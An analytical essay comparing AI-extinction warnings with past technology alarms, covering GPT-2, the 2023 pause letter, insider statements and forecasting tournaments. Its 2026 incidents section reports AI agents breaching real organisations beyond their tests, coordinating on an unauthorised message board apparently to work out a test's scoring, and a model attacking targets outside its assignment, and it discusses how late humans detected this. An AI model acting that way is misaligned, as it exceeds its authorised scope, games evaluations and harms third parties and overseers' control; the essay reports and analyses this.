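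An October 2025 essay, "The Doomers Were Right", argued against the sceptics that past critics of new technology and customs had often predicted the consequences correctly, and that we think them foolish only because we no longer share their values. For example, we don't recite poetry or sing together as people once did, and children no longer roam alone. Commenters objected that the essay chose its cases as selectively as the sceptics do, leaving out failed predictions such as the Rapture and the claim that gay marriage would lead to legal bestiality.

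Another commenter made what seems to me the more important objection, that a decline in poetry recitals has very little to do with extinction.

Most of the sceptics' examples have the same mismatch. Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist, has said that people once considered "everything from trains to electricity" the end of the world. Victorian doctors did worry that the jolting of trains would drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several fatal accidents. But these were fears of local harm, and there is no sign that any scientist of the time expected trains to end the world.

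Alarms about the end of the world, such as those over colliders and polywater, are a closer match to warnings about AI. There are few of them, and although all were false, nobody would have survived to record a true one. Physicists who examined the colliders also agreed that they were safe and could explain why, whereas AI researchers have reached no such agreement about AI.

### Whether the warners have already cried wolf

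Some critics say that people who warn about AI have their own record of false alarms. The journalist Kevin Roose has described a "crying wolf problem", in which people discount the warnings because companies keep releasing new systems and the world hasn't ended. The two most common examples are GPT-2 and the 2023 pause letter.

In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced a language model called GPT-2 but at first published only a much smaller version. It said it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, and it called holding the model back an experiment. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The worry was probably overblown for that model. But it was about spam and fake news, which hardly amounts to an alarm about catastrophe,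 and the precaution delayed the full release by nine months.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories asked whether people should develop minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them. No pause followed, and companies have since trained much more powerful systems without a catastrophe. This counts against anyone who thought the next generation of models would probably be fatal. The signatories did not claim that, give a date for a disaster, or say that GPT-4 was about to cause one.

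LeCun's argument about misuse is stronger. He told Time in 2023 (*Yann LeCun*) that open models had been available for several years and that nobody had used them on a large scale for disinformation, cyberattacks or designing pathogens. Anyone who had expected such harm from those early models was wrong.

Some campaigners also set their thresholds too low. In a 2023 report, The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, classed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetical operations as possible threats to humanity's existence if they were seriously misaligned, meaning they pursued the wrong goals. At least one model above the lower limit, Meta's Llama 2, was already free to download. The report proposed rules and did not predict a disaster, but a reader could easily have concluded that such models were dangerous.

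Alexander defends repeated warnings in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* with a hypothetical case. A doctor warns a patient that nobody knows whether 100 mg of an experimental drug is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor never predicted that any particular dose would kill, and each warning was sensible when given.

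How much less we should trust someone whose warning didn't come true depends on how likely they said the disaster was. Suppose we start out thinking two theories are equally likely. In the first, each new generation of AI has some fixed chance of causing a catastrophe, and in the second, that chance is zero. Five generations then pass without a catastrophe.

- If the first theory put the chance at 2% per generation, our confidence in it should fall from 50% to about 47%.
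- If it put the chance at 50%, our confidence should fall to about 3%.

So after five generations without the predicted disaster, a confident warner loses nearly all credibility, while a cautious one loses very little. Alexander accepts this, and agrees that people should stop listening to the woman in his example, who announces before every election that one party will end democracy if it wins, especially if she claims to be nearly certain.

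He thinks AI differs from the elections because it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful, as a drug does at higher doses. He writes that it would be surprising if AI still could not hack important systems in 2500. That is hard to dispute, but it supports only the claim that AI will eventually be dangerous in some way. A sceptic can accept that stronger systems will be better at hacking and still deny that any of them will threaten humanity.

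Warnings without a date have the opposite weakness, since no event can refute them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic people to warn about AI, has repeatedly declined to say when he expects disaster. The years without a disaster are little evidence of whether he is right, but he can't claim credit for accuracy either. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, was more definite. In 2023 he predicted AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast cannot fail until 2043.

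### From outsiders to insiders

In the early 2000s, warnings about AI came mostly from outsiders. Edge's *The Myth Of AI* mentions two of them. Bill Joy, who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist, covered similar dangers in his book *Our Final Hour*. Joy knew a great deal about computers, but neither man was an AI researcher.

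By 2023 many of the people giving the warning were building the technology. That May, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the 2018 Turing Award, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and other leading laboratories also signed it, as did many of their scientists. In 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier".

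The alarm about AI therefore no longer belongs to outsiders, so their past failures are weak evidence against it. It could still be wrong, since experts also backed the influenza and polywater alarms. Experts on AI are also divided. LeCun rejects the warnings, while Alexander cites a survey suggesting that the median AI researcher would put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10%. Alexander's own estimate is 33%.

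Insiders have their own motives, and critics have accused them of two, the first of which is commercial. LeCun says that companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are lobbying to make it effectively illegal to publish models for anyone to use, which would remove some of their competitors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants more work on AI safety but doubts that human-level AI is near, thinks the warnings have helped the companies whatever the motive. He writes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the campaign's biggest effect was to make AI companies "far more powerful than they deserve to be", largely because of promises they have not kept.

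The second accusation is hypocrisy. The Decoder reports that LeCun called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, intellectually dishonest for warning about the dangers of AI while building more powerful systems. The charge may be fair, but hypocrisy would not make Amodei's warnings false.

Companies have exaggerated danger for profit before. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, publicised the dangers of his rivals' alternating current and arranged for it to kill animals in public. But he insisted that his own product was safe, whereas AI companies that warn of extinction are talking about the kind of product they sell. That is an unusual way to attract customers, though it may impress investors who want to own something powerful.

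The sceptics have interests too. LeCun worked for years at Meta, which gave its models away, and he now runs a company that is developing an alternative to language models. Both sides have interests, so a company's decision to cancel a profitable release because of a safety problem is better evidence of risk than a letter it publishes.

### What the AI incidents of 2026 add

In 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the computers of real organisations. The largest incident began on 11 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About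 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

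In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, with some of its safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model carried out a complete attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. The same month Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of the next version because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That decision presumably cost the company money, so it is better evidence of concern than a public statement would be.

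These incidents help in applying the five markers that fitted earlier alarms with varying success.

| Marker | How the alarm about AI fares |
|---|---|
| A harmless natural precedent | None, since nature has produced no machines more capable than people |
| Checkable before the disaster | Partly: researchers can test whether agents exceed their instructions, but not whether AI will cause extinction |
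| Strengthened by new data | Yes for loss of control on a small scale; hardly any data on catastrophe |
| Qualified critics came round | Some did, including Hinton; LeCun and others did not |
| Critics attack only its strangeness | No, the leading critics also dispute the mechanism |

The lack of a reassuring precedent matters most. Cosmic rays had long produced collisions like those in particle colliders without destroying the Earth, and nobody can point to anything similar for AI. This is only weak evidence for the alarm, though, because the Kuwait oil fires also lacked such a precedent and the warnings about them proved overblown.

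The incidents provide part of an answer to the critics' arguments about mechanism. LeCun argues that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that people can switch off a machine in a data centre. The incidents don't bear much on the first argument. As for the second, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to do well on a test, and there was no sign that they wanted power. This supports LeCun's view of their motives, but it also shows that a system can do damage without wanting to dominate.

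They count most clearly against relying on the off switch, because someone has to know when to use it. OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it knew what they had done, but it did not establish that they were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

LeCun had also dismissed the alarm that spring over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic said was unusually good at finding security flaws. He called the reaction "BS from self-delusion", according to Telecom Live (2026), and endorsed a security company's claim that smaller, cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. If that was right, Anthropic had exaggerated how special its model was, but the claim was not reassuring, because it meant that the ability to find such flaws was more widespread than people had thought.

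These incidents don't show that AI will cause a catastrophe. The agents had been given hacking tasks, some of the tests were badly configured, and people stopped the attacks and repaired the damage. Ordinary security failures like these would be likely even if AI never threatened humanity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such incidents had a 90% chance of happening by now if the warning of catastrophe is right and 50% if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, and someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 5% should raise it to about 9%.

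The incidents are stronger evidence for the narrower claim that developers cannot yet reliably keep capable agents within their instructions. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor also suggests that the problem may get worse as models become more capable, as in Alexander's example of the rising dose. However, two models are too few to establish a trend.

### How forecasters use the record

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants to test what happens when people who disagree about such risks argue at length. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions, and most of the others were experts on particular risks. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored until then, the organisers rewarded people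 on the distant questions for predicting what other participants would say.

The institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) gives these median forecasts. Extinction here means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive, and a catastrophe means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
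| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Each group may have been biased. People who already fear a danger are more likely to become experts on it, and superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions about the next year or so, where expecting little change usually works well.

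In the spring of 2023 the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks to try to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the worried group's final median estimate of the probability that an AI catastrophe would end or nearly end humanity by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

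Much of the disagreement was about base rates. The sceptics argued that few things have come close to wiping out humanity and that the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence before expecting anything very different. The worried group thought machines more capable than people would be so unlike anything before them that the past was a poor guide. This is the dispute over reference classes again, and eight weeks of discussion did not settle it.

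The two groups also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by independent evaluators that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the groups expected even this to close only about a twentieth of the gap between them. The July attack met at most a small part of that test, so by their own account it should not have moved either side very far.

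The sceptics and the worried group were much closer about the long run. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of about 30% to a very bad outcome connected with AI, such as extinction or a large fall in human wellbeing, and the worried group gave about 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would arrive.

Later events have tested the forecasters' predictions about how fast AI would progress. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions. On four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

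Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, including at mathematics contests, and the more sceptical group was further off. This counts against the assumption of slow change that helped keep the sceptics' estimates of extinction risk low. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the subjects in the tournament, and people with better short-term forecasts did not give noticeably higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. The sceptics' larger errors about AI progress therefore don't show that their extinction estimates are wrong.

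The pattern seems to have continued. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about artificial general intelligence, strictly defined as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The institute has also said this year that recent test results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

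The sceptics' lower figures would not make the risk negligible. A 0.12% chance of losing 8 billion people equals nearly 10 million deaths on average. A precaution that removed a tenth of that risk would save about a million lives on average, which would justify a good deal of testing and outside inspection, though not necessarily a halt to AI development.
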